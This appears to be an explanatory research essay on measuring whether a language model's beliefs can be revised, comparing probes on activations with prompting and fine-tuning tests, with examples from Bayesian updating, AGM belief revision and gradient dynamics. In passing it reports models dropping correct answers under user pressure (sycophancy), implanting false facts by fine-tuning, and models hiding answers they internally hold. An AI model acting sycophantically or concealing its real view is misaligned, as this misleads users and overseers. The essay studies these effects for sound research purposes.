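# Testing whether a trained model's beliefs can be revised: reading its internal states versus intervening and watching them change

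## What it means for a model's belief to be revisable

A large language model learns many claims about the world as it is trained to predict text. To find out which of those claims it treats as true, researchers can read its internal state at a single moment, or they can change something, such as its input or the model itself, and record how its answers shift. The results do not always agree, so anyone who wants to correct a model's mistake, or check that a correction worked, needs to know what each method can show.

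A tester could ask whether a model believes that cakes bake at 350°F (about 177°C), whether it would drop the claim given good evidence for another temperature, and whether further training would change the belief. The tester could also ask whether a change would spread to related claims, such as how long a bakery's ovens last. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this case. They trained a model on documents that put the temperature at 450°F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on heat wear. The model reasoned from 450°F, whereas one that had merely memorised a sentence about cakes would have budgeted as before.

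### Weights, activations and credences

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the result. The model then uses the last token's list at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

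A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Training sets the model's weights, which determine how it computes those activations. In pre-training, the developer gives the model the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The developer repeats this across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of data.

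None of these numbers is labelled as a belief. Here a belief is a state of the model that treats a claim as true or likely and guides its answers across contexts, with no assumption about consciousness. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that a raccoon's state could be called a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief without changing the logic for predicting its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also attributes beliefs in purely predictive terms, and allows that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. It also warns against assuming that models respond to evidence by the mechanisms humans use. So even a tester who attributes beliefs to a model has to measure separately whether they can be revised.

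Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is the probability that a model assigns to a claim. Bets can reveal people's credences, since someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the dollar. Testers instead ask the model for a number, compute one from the probabilities it gives to answers such as "true" and "false", or estimate one from its activations, and these methods may give different numbers.

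### Revision in context and revision of the weights

Suppose a user pastes in test-kitchen results that favour 325°F, and the model's answers change. This is revision in context. Only the activations differ, and the weights stay the same, so a new conversation starts without the revision. (Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but that still only changes the prompt.) Fine-tuning on the same results would change the weights, so the new answer would also appear in later conversations with people who had never seen the results.

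Prompting and training can lead a model to the same answer but affect the model differently. Slocum and colleagues gave some models false facts in the prompt and taught them to others by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. Both groups used the false facts in estimates several steps removed from the original claim. But when an adversarial model argued against the facts, the prompted models gave them up much more readily than the fine-tuned ones.

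The boundary between beliefs trained into a model and beliefs supplied in its prompt is somewhat blurred. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They hoped the model would then treat anything in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the share of answers that acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86. Training changed how the model uses its prompt, but each particular belief still came from the tag. These beliefs held up less well under push-back from the user than beliefs that synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) had put directly into the weights.

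Changes in belief also differ in how closely they track the quality of the evidence. A careful reader should learn less from an unreliable source. In the ablations of *Believe It or Not*, however, the apparent credibility of the training documents had little effect on what the model learned; consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more. A lasting change to the weights is therefore a weak sign that the model has weighed the evidence.

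### Criteria for belief, and what they leave out

Hase and colleagues proposed looking for belief in the pattern of a model's answers. One measure was consistency under paraphrase, the share of reworded pairs that get the same answer. Another was consistency under entailment. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should accept "A viper has a brain", and by the contrapositive, a model that rejects the second sentence should reject the first. They tested models of about 100 million parameters, very small by present standards. Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. On the first set, it was 91.8% for correct answers and 61.4% for incorrect ones. Accuracy on entailed claims reached 85.6%, but the models' answers were consistent with the contrapositive only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities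 to a limited extent.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model. They ask when an internal representation, which a tester might find with a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property such as truth from activations), deserves to count as belief-like, and they give four criteria, all matters of degree:

- Accuracy: on well-settled questions that the model should get right, the representation mostly marks truths as true.
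- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording, so that a high credence in a claim goes with a low one in its negation.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects, for oven temperatures as well as capital cities.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output.

The accuracy requirement applies to the whole set of questions, so a model with one implanted error about cakes can still meet it. But accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes that had scored above 80% on common facts. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences.

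Neither set of criteria requires a test of whether the model responds to evidence. Hase and colleagues list sensitivity to new information among the marks of a believer, but they updated the model without giving it evidence. They used an optimizer, which adjusts the weights until the model gives an answer that the experimenter has picked in advance. Ordinary optimizers produced the chosen answer for 98% to 100% of single targets. The edits also changed other answers. On one dataset, after an edit to one fact about a person, only 41.5% of the model's answers to a logically unrelated question about the same person stayed the same. These results show that the model's answers can be changed, but not that the model could revise them in response to evidence.

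Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, so a representation could satisfy all four criteria and never change in response to evidence. The usual philosophical standard for change is Bayesian conditionalization, which they write as P₁ = P₀(· | E). After learning E and nothing stronger, one's new credence in any claim should equal one's old credence in that claim given E. Suppose a model had credence 0.95 in the 350°F claim and then met a report ten times more likely to appear if the claim were false than if it were true. The odds should fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, and the credence to about 0.66. In real conversations nobody knows these numbers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) accordingly uses Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted, without assuming that models follow it. Herrmann and Levinstein add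 that philosophers dispute rules about change more than rules about consistency at a single time. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they hesitate to require it when the weights change.

### Must a belief be revisable?

Some philosophers hold that a state that can't be revised isn't a belief. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) argues that anyone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it is rationally obliged to revise the belief, though other obligations may outweigh this one. Helton adds that people are obliged to revise a state only if they can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. For instance, a person who reads no Mandarin is not irrational for keeping a belief that a Mandarin text refutes, even though she could take a course. Helton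 concludes that believers must be able to revise their beliefs, and that a state they can't revise is something else, perhaps a supposition or a pretence. Because the condition concerns ability, people who could change their minds but seldom do still count as believers.

Helton tests the view on a hard case. Sheryl has good evidence that her local farmer's market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to give up that one idea. She sees flyers for the new Sunday market and wanders into it by accident, but she keeps telling people the market is on Fridays and turning up then with her shopping bags. Helton says Sheryl does not believe the market is on Fridays, though most of us would say she does. Helton argues that sincere assertion, action and inference are weaker signs of belief than they look, since pretences can guide action and suppositions can serve as premises.

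Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, replies with the example of a man so depressed that he cannot see how loved he is. Depression erodes his ability to respond to evidence about himself, and the ability returns when the depression lifts. It seems perverse to deny that he had beliefs about himself while he was depressed. Ganapini also doubts that the ability to respond to evidence separates belief from imagination, since a child who pretends that a banana is a phone can drop the idea when the game ends. She proposes instead that a believer who detects a conflict between a belief and other attitudes will be moved to repair it, though not necessarily in the direction of the evidence.

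Helton's distinction between skills a person has now and skills they might acquire is hard to apply to models. A model takes in evidence from a prompt using mechanisms it already has. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which hold both those mechanisms and whatever the model believes, so a model that drops 350°F only after fine-tuning looks a little like the person who has taken the Mandarin course. On a strict reading, only revision in context would count. But the reply about depression seems strong enough to keep revisability out of the definition of belief. A state that guides a model's answers across contexts matters to a tester even if no evidence will shift it, and the tester can then measure how strongly it resists revision (its entrenchment).

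### Changes that resemble revision

Revision here means a change of belief that comes from evidence or training bearing on the claim. A model can also arrive at the same answer in other ways, which would not count as revision.

A model can change its answer under pressure from the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. To isolate the effect of pressure, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares a bare challenge, in which the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", with a reference note that contains real evidence. It also presents the same note as the user's own opinion to test whether the source matters.

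*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines the distinction formally. Write π for the model's distribution over answers, Q for the question, C for the evidence in the context and P for the pressure. A model is pressure-independent if π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q), meaning that adding pressure doesn't change its answers. It is evidence-responsive if π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q), meaning that different evidence changes its answers. A model that ignores both pressure and evidence meets the first condition but fails the second. The second condition is weak, because it requires the answers to change but not to change correctly. Even a change in the right direction can be misleading, because the evidence may not have caused it. *BASIL* (2025) found that where models had moved too little on the evidence, social pressure tended to push them closer to the Bayesian answer by accident.

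Role-play is harder to detect, because a model may answer as a character who thinks cakes bake at 450°F while its own view stays the same. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as a failure if it cited the prompt as the source of the fact. The original model did this almost every time it went along with a prompt. They later trained a model not to cite the prompt, and they concede that this makes the measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

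A model may also suppress an answer that its internal states still represent as true. Behaviour alone will not reveal this, which is one reason to use probes. If a probe still classifies the 450°F claim as false while the model asserts it, the old belief may have survived.

Training can also cause forgetting, which damages what the model had learned without putting a reasoned alternative in its place. Hase and colleagues give an extreme case. They took an editing method trained to make single changes and applied it ten times in a row, after which only 0.05% of the model's other answers on one dataset were the same as before. A tester who asks only about the targeted belief could mistake this damage for a change of mind.

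A revision should change the beliefs that depend on the old one and leave the rest alone, so it helps to ask the model about related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of training on the discovery of a new planet, which might raise a model's credence that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. Such effects can be weaker for less closely related claims. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's stated views less on questions that were further in meaning from the training material.

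The methods divide into static readings, which measure a model's activations, outputs or weights at one moment without changing them, and dynamic tests, which measure how the model changes when its activations, input or weights change.

| Method | Type | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Static | Reads from activations whether the model treats the claim as true |
| Activation intervention | Dynamic | Replaces or shifts activations and checks whether the answer changes |
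| Evidence in the prompt | Dynamic | Adds evidence and measures the change in credence |
| Tracking through a conversation | Dynamic | Repeats an internal reading as new material arrives |
| Fine-tuning on a contrary claim | Dynamic | Trains against the belief, then tests how far and how firmly it has changed |
| Training on small new tasks | Dynamic | Teaches something narrow and sees what the model generalizes from it |
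| Comparing checkpoints | Dynamic | Measures saved copies of the weights from successive points in training |
| Prediction from the untouched model | Static | Uses readings from before training to forecast its effects |

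## Why the present state of a belief does not settle how it will change

Two believers can give the same answer to every question a tester asks and still respond differently to the same new evidence. There are small examples of this in probability theory, logic and the mathematics of neural networks. In each example, the tester's measurement is accurate but leaves out something that affects how the belief will change. The examples also help show what a fuller measurement would have to include.

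### Two coins at even odds

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each have a coin, and each thinks the next toss has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. The newcomer knows nothing about her coin. The veteran has tossed his many times and seen heads about half the time. Statisticians often describe a person's opinion about a coin's true chance of heads with a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), over the possible values of that chance. The person's credence in heads on the next toss is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β). By Bayes' rule, each head adds 1 to α and each tail adds 1 to β.

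The newcomer might start at Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible bias as equally likely, and the veteran at Beta(100, 100), so both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. After five heads in a row, the newcomer moves to Beta(6, 1), and her credence rises to 6/7, or 0.857. The veteran moves to Beta(105, 100), and his rises only to 105/205, or 0.512. Measuring their credences before the tosses would not have shown that they would respond differently.

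After n tosses, the new credence is a weighted average of the old credence and the share of heads among the new tosses, with the new tosses weighted by n/(α + β + n). For five tosses, that weight is 5/7 for the newcomer and 5/205 for the veteran. The credence depends only on the ratio of α to β, but the weight depends on their sum, so a reading of the credence leaves out the weight. *Credal resilience*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses this term for the degree to which a credence is expected to change in response to new evidence. It gives a similar example, with one coin that someone has flipped thousands of times and another that might be biased either way.

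Resilience can also change while the credence stays the same. If the newcomer sees 99 heads and 99 tails, she ends at Beta(100, 100), still with a credence of 0.5. It would now take far more evidence to change her credence, but a tester who compared only her credences before and after might conclude that she had learned nothing. Similarly, a belief may become easier or harder to revise during a round of training even if a probe gives the same result before and after.

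The same problem arises for claims that don't involve repeated tosses, which are most of the claims a tester cares about. In the earlier baking example, a report ten times more likely if the 350°F claim was false lowered a credence of 0.95 to about 0.66. Someone who trusts the source less, and thinks the report is only twice as likely if the claim is false, should lower their odds from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, a credence of 0.90. Someone who thinks such reports are equally likely either way should stay at 0.95. All three start with the same credence in the claim and differ only in what they believe about the source.

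### The same beliefs, revised differently

Logicians reached a similar conclusion without using probabilities. The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents a believer by a belief set K, which contains the sentences she accepts and everything that follows from them. (This is an idealization, since nobody draws every consequence of what they believe.) To revise K by a new sentence p, the believer first removes enough from K that it no longer implies "not p", then adds p. In symbols, K∗p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ÷ stands for removal.

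There is often more than one way to do the removal. The theory sets conditions that any revision must meet. For instance, the result must contain p, must be consistent if p is, and may contain only what follows from K and p together. But many different revisions of the same belief set meet all of these conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) has an example with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe the following:

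- The Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidize the steel industry (p).
- Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for the proposal (q).
- Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it (p ↔ q).

Abe and Bob both believe that the party will support a proposal, that Ms. Smith will vote for it, and that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Any two of these beliefs imply the third. Abe believes independently that Ms. Smith will vote for the proposal, while Bob only inferred it from the party's support and the link between her vote and the party's position. Both then learn that the party will not support the proposal. They can't keep both of their other beliefs, because together those imply that it will. Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the proposal, so he gives up the link. Bob keeps the link and concludes that she won't.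 If a tester had asked them about all three beliefs beforehand, both would have answered "true" each time. The encyclopedia entry calls their initial beliefs statically equivalent but not dynamically equivalent.

The theory needs more than the belief set to determine what a believer will give up. Gärdenfors proposed an entrenchment ordering, which ranks sentences by their value in inquiry and deliberation. The believer gives up the lowest-ranked sentences most readily. More exactly, when she gives up p, she keeps another belief q if and only if "p or q" ranks above p.

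Under this rule, Abe and Bob each keep the belief about Ms. Smith's steel vote if "p or q" ranks above p, and they keep the link if "p or not q" ranks above p. These two sentences together imply p, so the postulates for entrenchment require at least one of them to rank no higher than p. In Abe's ranking that sentence is "p or not q", and in Bob's it is "p or q". If neither ranked above p, a believer would drop both the belief about the vote and the link, and have no opinion about what Ms. Smith will do.

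Abe and Bob's orderings cannot be derived from their belief sets alone. They accept exactly the same sentences, so any ordering derived this way would be the same for both, and they would have to revise in the same way. *Belief Revision*, a critical discussion of AGM, allows that such orderings may be logically determinate, but adds that they could instead reflect personal preferences.

Even a tester who knew the ordering could predict only a single revision. The basic theory takes a belief set and an ordering and produces a new belief set, but not a new ordering for the next piece of evidence. Nayak argues that any solution must represent both the belief state and the incoming evidence as entrenchment relations, so that each revision yields a new relation as well as new beliefs. Entrenchment measured before a model is first corrected may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond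 to a second correction.

AGM also assumes that the believer always accepts the new sentence. In some later versions, she accepts it only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise keeps her beliefs unchanged. Two believers could then have the same beliefs and entrenchment ordering but differ in which new sentences they would accept.

### The same outputs, trained differently

Ren (2025) analyses fine-tuning in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* by asking how training on one example changes the model's confidence on another. The calculation for a single training step is short.

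Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let L be the loss, a measure of the error on a training example x′. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The loss depends on the weights only through the output f(x′), so by the chain rule ∇L equals ∇f(x′) multiplied by ∂L/∂f(x′). For a small step, the output for any other input x changes by roughly ∇f(x) times the change in the weights. Putting these together gives

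Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) ∂L/∂f(x′).

The last factor measures how far the network's output on the training example is from the target, and a tester can calculate it from that output. The dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters the output for x′ also alters the output for x. It depends on how the outputs would respond if the weights changed, so a tester cannot calculate it from the outputs alone.

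Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this kind of analysis to language models, which produce a score for every token in their vocabulary instead of a single number. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the resulting formula for one predicted token. In this formula, the dot product becomes a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, and an extra factor converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula leaves out an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

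The dot product can differ between two networks with identical outputs, even if each network has only two weights. Suppose each network computes f(x) = a·b·x by multiplying the input by b to get the value of a hidden unit, then multiplying that value by a to get the output. One network has weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and the other has (10, 0.1). Both return every input unchanged.

A probe fitted to the hidden unit of either network can predict without error whether the output will be above 0.5. The hidden unit equals x in the (1, 1) network and 0.1x in the (10, 0.1) network, so the probe for the first will have a threshold of 0.5 and the probe for the second a threshold of 0.05.

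We now train each network for one step on the input x = 1, with target y = 0, loss L = ½(f − y)² and a learning rate of 0.01. Both outputs start at 1, so ∂L/∂f = 1 for both networks. Since ∂f/∂a = b and ∂f/∂b = a at this input, the step subtracts 0.01·b from a and 0.01·a from b.

- In the (1, 1) network both weights fall to 0.99, and the output falls from 1 to about 0.98.
- In the (10, 0.1) network, a falls only to 9.999 but b falls from 0.1 to 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

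Here the dot product is a² + b², which is 2 for the (1, 1) network and 100.01 for the other. The (1, 1) network would need about 50 such steps to bring its output down to a half.

Larger networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive constant, and dividing all the weights out of it by the same constant, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks that are equivalent in this way can compute very different functions after a single gradient descent update. When the weights into and out of a unit are very different in size, an update can greatly increase the small weights while hardly changing the large ones.

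How a network changes also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that if the updates scale along with the weights, two networks that differ only by rescaling keep computing the same function throughout training. In the two-weight example, a rule that multiplies each gradient by the square of its weight has this property. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between this rule and plain gradient descent, because its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

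| Update rule (learning rate 0.01) | Output of (1, 1) after one step | Output of (10, 0.1) after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.98 | 0 |
| Adam | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times squared weight | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Even with a complete description of the network, a tester cannot predict how it will change without also knowing the optimizer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys several optimizers designed to remove the effect of rescaling. It also notes that networks with batch normalization, which standardizes the values passing through a layer, have their own scaling symmetry.

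Internal representations can vary far more than the two-weight network suggests. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every combination of weights that solves a given task equally well in a linear network with two layers of weights. When they moved a network at random among these solutions, its outputs for the task stayed the same, but a linear decoder (in effect, a probe) fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate. They also altered the weights of a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every image in the training set to the same class as before. A change in a fixed probe's output is therefore weak evidence that the network's behaviour has changed, and even weaker evidence about how the network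 would respond to training.

### What a fuller snapshot could settle

Revision can still be predicted. Training is a calculation, and anyone who has the full weights, the training data in order, the optimizer and its settings, and any random numbers it uses can work out the result exactly. For the two-weight network, a, b, the training example and the update rule are enough. Evidence in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the weights already determine how the model will respond to anything a user might supply. The argument rules out inferring revision from a narrow reading, such as a single credence, a list of accepted sentences or the output of a probe, but not from every snapshot.

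In practice, though, testers would usually use a full snapshot of a model by running it. A tester who copies the model, gives the copy some evidence and records its answers has carried out a dynamic test. A more interesting possibility is a static reading that gives more information than a single credence but takes much less work than running every test.

The coin example shows that such readings can exist. The newcomer, at Beta(1, 1), and the veteran, at Beta(100, 100), agree about the next toss, but the newcomer puts the chance that the next two both land heads at 1/3 and the veteran puts it at about 0.251. A tester could therefore tell them apart without showing them any tosses. The tester could also ask how likely a sixth head would be if the next five tosses all landed heads. Someone who follows Bayes' rule would give the same number now as after seeing the five heads. If a model's activations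 encoded its whole distribution over the possibilities, not just its average, a probe could in principle recover this information too.

A similar idea in logic goes back to the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. On the Ramsey test, a person believes "if p, then q" if and only if she would believe q after revising her beliefs to accept p. Abe would accept "if the party withdraws its support, Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy", and Bob would reject it. Such conditionals are hard to fit into AGM, because Gärdenfors proved that if belief sets contain conditionals that obey the Ramsey test, revision cannot also satisfy a set of plausible postulates. One response is to accept the test but keep the conditionals out of the belief set, treating them as facts about how a person revises her beliefs rather than as beliefs she holds.

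In practice, the tester also has to put the supposition in the language model's prompt, where it may affect the model in much the same way as evidence would. The model's answer to a hypothetical question may also differ from its response to the actual evidence, so the tester still has to check that response.

Gradients are another kind of richer reading, which a tester can compute without changing the model. In the two-weight example they give a good forecast. The one-step formula predicts that the output will fall by 0.02 in the (1, 1) network and by 1.0001 in the other, and the true falls are 0.0199 and 1. Over many steps the forecast may drift, because the dot products between gradients change as the weights move. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that these dot products stay nearly constant in very wide networks that start from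 suitable weights and train at a small learning rate. For language models, it relies on a weaker finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. How well such forecasts work in real models has to be tested.

The information a tester needs also depends on the kind of revision. The (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) networks respond identically to every input. If two language models were related in this way, they would give the same answers to every prompt, including prompts full of contrary evidence. Testing in context could not reveal that one of them would lose a belief after a single step of fine-tuning while the other would barely change. Knowing how a model maps prompts to answers is enough to predict revision in context, but predicting the effect of fine-tuning also requires knowing how the weights produce that mapping.

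Knowing how a state came about also helps. Someone who began at Beta(1, 1) and now has a credence of 0.99 must have seen at least 98 tosses, so her credence is probably quite resilient, whereas a credence of 0.5 could come from no tosses or from thousands. Similarly, gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged in the two-weight network. If both weights start close to zero, they stay nearly equal in size, and training will never produce anything like (10, 0.1). Braun and colleagues suggest that training may more generally favour solutions with small weights, which are also less sensitive to random noise in the weights. Pairs of networks as different as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) may then be rare among models trained in the usual way. A narrow reading could still predict revision fairly well across such models, but a tester would have to show this by experiment.

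## Reading a belief from activations with a probe

A probe's score for a statement is a narrow reading of a model's internal state. To learn whether a model treats 350°F as the right temperature for baking cakes, a tester trains the probe on other statements whose truth nobody disputes, checks it on subjects left out of its training, and then applies it to the cake claim. The choices made at each step can change the result.

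### Writing the statements

The training set needs roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, or a probe could score well by labeling everything true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y". They kept to simple claims that the model had almost certainly learned, so that a low score would not just reflect gaps in what it had learned. A template holds sentence structure fixed, but a probe trained on only one may learn something peculiar to it, so it helps to use several.

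Single words need balancing too. If 350°F appears only in true statements, a probe can learn to detect the number instead of the truth. The tester could add "350°F is colder than 300°F" to the false statements.

True sentences also tend to be more probable text, so a probe might detect probability instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of their city statements and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model still rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Mixing affirmative and negated statements weakens the link between probability and truth.

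The tester should keep the target claim and closely related claims out of the probe's training set. If the tester trains the probe on "Cakes bake at 450°F" with the label "false", the probe may later output "false" for that claim only because it learned that label.

### Choosing a token and a layer

The activations at "Cakes" cannot reflect a temperature that comes later in the sentence, so testers usually read activations at the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark first checked which positions mattered by copying activations from a true statement into a false one and seeing how the model's true-or-false answer changed. In LLaMA-2-13B, one group of activations that mattered was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They chose the full stop, at layer 15, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China".

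The last token may not be the best place to read every model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probes on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the two-way, last-token probes were less accurate and generalized worse. The paper also used a third class, "neither", for statements that are not clearly true or false. A two-way probe would label a claim about cakes true or false even if the model had no view about cakes.

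Testers usually train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that performs best. Middle layers are a common choice because the earliest layers mostly represent individual words and the last ones mostly help predict the next token. Testers should choose the layer using a separate set of statements, because choosing the one that does best on the final test inflates the result.

### Fitting the classifier

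A logistic probe computes

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to give the correct labels high probability. Most testers also penalize large weights.

A mass-mean probe needs no such search. The tester averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false ones to get μ⁻, then takes the difference:

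θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(x) = σ(θ·x),

after subtracting the overall mean from every x.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A true statement contributes (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0). A statement about food also contributes (0.5, 1), and one about anything else contributes (−0.5, −1). The mean activation is then (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference between the means is θ = (2, 0), which is the direction of truth. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is (2, −1).

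| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic score, with w = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about food | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| True, about something else | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| False, about food | (−0.5, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| False, about something else | (−1.5, −1) | −3 | −2 |

Both probes get all four right, but the logistic probe has tilted away from the truth direction to cancel the effect of food. The tilt helps if new statements vary in the same way. A false statement with three times the food contribution sits at (0.5, 3), where the logistic probe correctly scores it −2 and the mass-mean probe wrongly scores it 1. But the tilt can cause errors when something other than food changes the second number. If a new format adds 4 to it, a true food statement sits at (1.5, 5), where the logistic probe wrongly scores it −2 and the mass-mean probe correctly scores it 3.

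For new statements like the training ones, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class means. They leave the correction out for other kinds of statement. If the example had a little random noise, the correction would tilt the mass-mean probe almost to (2, −1) as well. Mass-mean probes generalized about as well as logistic ones in their two larger models, but worse in the smallest.

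### Testing the probe, then reading the claim

A probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Testers often report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high when a change of format shifts every score upwards. The tester then needs known true and false statements in the new format to find the new threshold that separates true from false.

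For the cake claim, the tester scores several wordings of "Cakes bake at 350°F", the same wordings with 450°F, and the negations of both, then compares the scores with those of familiar facts and falsehoods in the same format.

The resulting number depends on how the tester trained the probe as well as on the model, so it is not the model's credence. In the example above, doubling the logistic weights raises the probability for the first statement from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing any classification.

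### Controls

A flexible enough probe can learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags meant nothing, a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined

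selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. These results favour a simple probe unless a more complex one does clearly better.

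Adapting the control to truth takes some care. If the tester gives every statement its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen statements, and the control accuracy will be about 50% however flexible the probe is. The labels need to be tied to something that recurs across statements, such as the city or the temperature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run, and early states succeed more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263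 in the other.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. That seems too generous, because a probe that detected probable text rather than truth would also score higher on the real labels than on random ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike language, since it gives each word one fixed label, so "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. It also objects that the control can elicit nothing beyond memorisation. Random labels test the probe's capacity, so other controls are needed for properties that accompany truth.

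One such control trains the same probe on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a decoded property as learned by the network only if no equally simple function of the input yields it. This condition is hard to meet because statistics about which words occur together already encode some facts, such as countries' capitals, in a roughly linear form. If a probe on averaged word embeddings can sort the statements, the tester has no reason yet to conclude that the model judges the whole sentence.

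Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were good at telling true statements from false ones on datasets where the true statements tended to be more probable, but did worse than chance on datasets where they didn't. The model's activations therefore held information about truth beyond how plausible the text was.

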